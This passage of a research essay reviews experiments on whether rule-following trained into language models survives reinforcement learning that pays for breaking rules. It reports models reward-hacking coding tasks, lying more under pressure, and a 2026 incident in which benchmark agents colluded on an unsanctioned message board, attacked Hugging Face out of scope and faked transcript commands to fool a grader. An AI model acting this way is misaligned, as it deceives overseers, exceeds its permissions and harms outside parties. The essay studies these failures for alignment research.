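The models still remembered the rule they had learned, but it no longer took priority. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the constitution-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

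In the second experiment, the training on hackable coding tasks described earlier, rewarding answers that followed the constitution did not reduce hacking. Questions graded against the constitution made up about a quarter of each training step, five times the share that Jagadeesh and colleagues used, and some were about gaming a metric. But each question was a single exchange, whereas the coding tasks took many steps, and Khursheed and colleagues suggest that constitution training in agentic tasks might have worked better.

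Some effects of the constitution survived outside the rewarded behavior. For example, the constitution-trained models still hacked short text tasks about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on a test of honesty under pressure, while the constitution-trained models barely changed.

The preference for America often faded during later reinforcement learning, even when nothing in that training opposed it and following the constitution was still rewarded. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, although both preferences came from the same constitution training. Lying also increased in one constitution-trained model after reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. That is the closest these experiments come to the erosion that the frequency-gap argument predicts.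 The uneven results suggest that some dispositions are much more fragile than others, for reasons beyond the number of training examples.

These results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, with one round of constitution training for each version. It made little difference which reasons the constitution gave for its rules, or whether it gave any. The researchers describe the opposing rewards as deliberately artificial. Every coding task they used for training was hackable, which is presumably untrue of a real company's training mixture.

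*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studies the same problem in four training games with built-in loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary task scores stayed the same or improved. The exploits transferred to other games in limited ways. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those copied from another model.

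### Rare constraints and opposed constraints

A constraint is merely rare if most tasks have no bearing on it. It is opposed if some tasks pay more for breaking it. The frequency-gap argument treats both situations as a shortage of constraint signals, but a simple calculation separates them. Let

- *q* be the share of tasks on which the grader checks the rule,
- *λ* be the penalty when it finds a violation,
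- *c* be the conflict rate, meaning the share of tasks on which breaking the rule earns extra outcome reward,
- *g* be the size of that extra reward.

If the grader catches every violation on the tasks it checks, a general habit of breaking the rule changes the average reward by

*cg* − *qλ*

Suppose the grader checks 5% of tasks, and both the penalty and the extra reward are 1. If 1% of tasks involve a conflict, the habit of breaking the rule loses an average of 0.04 per task, so training favors the rule. If 20% do, the habit gains an average of 0.15 per task, so training favors breaking the rule, even though the grader checks just as often.

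A model that can recognize conflicts could break the rule only on the tasks where they occur. If the grader checks those tasks no more often than others, the expected gain from each violation is *g* − *qλ*, or 0.95 in this example. The penalty would have to exceed 20 to make violations unprofitable, and GRPO would remove most of the effect of a penalty that large. So a model can learn to follow a rarely checked constraint in general and still break it in conflicts, where the constraint matters.

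The experiments differ on both points:

| Experiment | Constraint signal beside the outcome training | Did the reward pay for breaking the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 5% of the mixture | Not by design | Good conduct spread to most outside tests |
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 run | No safety training | Unknown | Following the grader increased |
| Khursheed and colleagues, harmful requests | Constitution reward on other prompts | Yes, for one style of request | Rule-breaking was slower but still reached 65% |
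| Khursheed and colleagues, coding | About a quarter of each step | Yes, in every coding task | Hacking did not fall |

Apart from the o3 run, which had no constraint signal by design, the row with the smallest constraint signal has the best result, so the signal's share alone can't explain the pattern. Opposition can explain it, and would also fit the earlier finding that a few conflicting examples undid much of the benefit of midtraining.

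However, the two studies are hard to compare directly. OpenAI used its own model and a realistic training mixture, while Khursheed and colleagues trained only adapters on a much smaller model. Khursheed's constitution had also failed to reduce hacking on one set of agentic coding tasks before training with any reward that conflicted with it. Part of the difference in their results may therefore come from how well each team taught its rules.

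The trained model's scores on mathematics, science and programming did not fall, which suggests but doesn't prove that good conduct seldom conflicted with success in OpenAI's standard mixture. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not vary the rate of such conflicts, so their experiment can't show how much conflict a 5% share could withstand.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure, but many agents looked for one anyway. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform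 for sharing AI models.

The agents recognized that the attack was out of scope. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were inclined to help their peers. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible to complete within the rules. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. An agent given one of these could score only by breaking the rules, so the conflict between outcome and constraint was severe. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the secret text that served as proof of a break-in, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any proof obtained by breaking the rules.

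Expecting that check did not make the agents follow the rule. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in faking some recorded commands, all in small tests. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents were trying to get around a constraint signal they only believed existed, as one would expect of a reward-seeker that thought it could fool the grader.

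It is tempting to read the incident as the frequency-gap argument come true, with agents that knew the rule but cared more about the result. METR's investigation can't establish that. How the behavior arose in training was outside its scope, and the investigators could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Several other causes are possible:

- OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onward. If those attempts earned reward, the training opposed the rule directly.
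- One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took on one another's projects.
- Impossible tasks may have pushed the agents into a search for cheats that they would not have started otherwise.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is easier to explain if training had made cooperation, or the group's success, a goal than if each agent was simply pursuing its own reward.

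To attribute the attack to frequency, investigators would need to know how often training had rewarded or penalized similar behavior, and what the model would have done with a different training mixture. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants access to run automated classifiers over the training data to count similar incidents, and to run ablation tests, which remove parts of the data to see how the behavior changes. Counting would show only that a pattern was common, so the ablations would have to establish whether it was a cause.

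### The missing experiment

None of these studies separately varied the constraint's share of training, the size of the penalty and the conflict rate. A small language model and a set of coding tasks would be enough for a first attempt. The model would write a report after each task, and the constraint would be to say honestly whether the tests had passed.

The researchers could set the conflict rate through the outcome grader. On most tasks, the grader would run the tests, so a false report would gain nothing. On a chosen fraction of tasks that the model usually fails, it would accept the model's report without running them, and a false claim of success would earn a reward of 1. A separate checker with access to the true results would examine a chosen share of all tasks and subtract a penalty for each false report. The prompt should not reveal whether the grader would run the tests or whether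 the checker was active, or the model could learn to be honest only when the prompt indicated a check.

With a penalty of 1, a general habit of false reporting would change the average reward as follows:

| Share of tasks checked | No conflict | 2% conflict | 20% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.005 | +0.015 | +0.195 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.30 |

If frequency is what matters, honesty should generalize less and less toward the top of the table, even without conflict. If opposition matters more, honesty should generalize well throughout the first column, and failures should cluster where the numbers are positive.

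Repeating all nine combinations with a penalty of 10 would show whether a larger penalty can make up for a lower frequency. A 5% share with a penalty of 10 reduces a habitual liar's average reward by as much as a 50% share with a penalty of 1. If both settings produced equally general honesty, only the product of share and penalty would matter. The researchers would need an algorithm that preserves the size of penalties, such as Dr. GRPO. Three repeats of each of the 18 combinations would take 54 training runs, plus a few without any checks for comparison.

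The model should also misreport fairly often at the start, because it learns nothing from a checker that finds no violations. Longer runs with a low share of tasks checked would separate the effect of that share from the effect of the number of checks. A run that checks 0.5% of tasks has to be ten times as long as one that checks 5% to include as many checks. The number of task types should stay fixed, because in *Physics of RL* that number alone can determine whether a general pattern takes over.

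The final test would use unfamiliar kinds of tasks, some where honesty has no downside and some where it means admitting failure. Researchers could then give copies of the most honest models opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If a model stayed honest while believing that its grader rewarded false reports, it would have learned more than to expect its reports to be checked.
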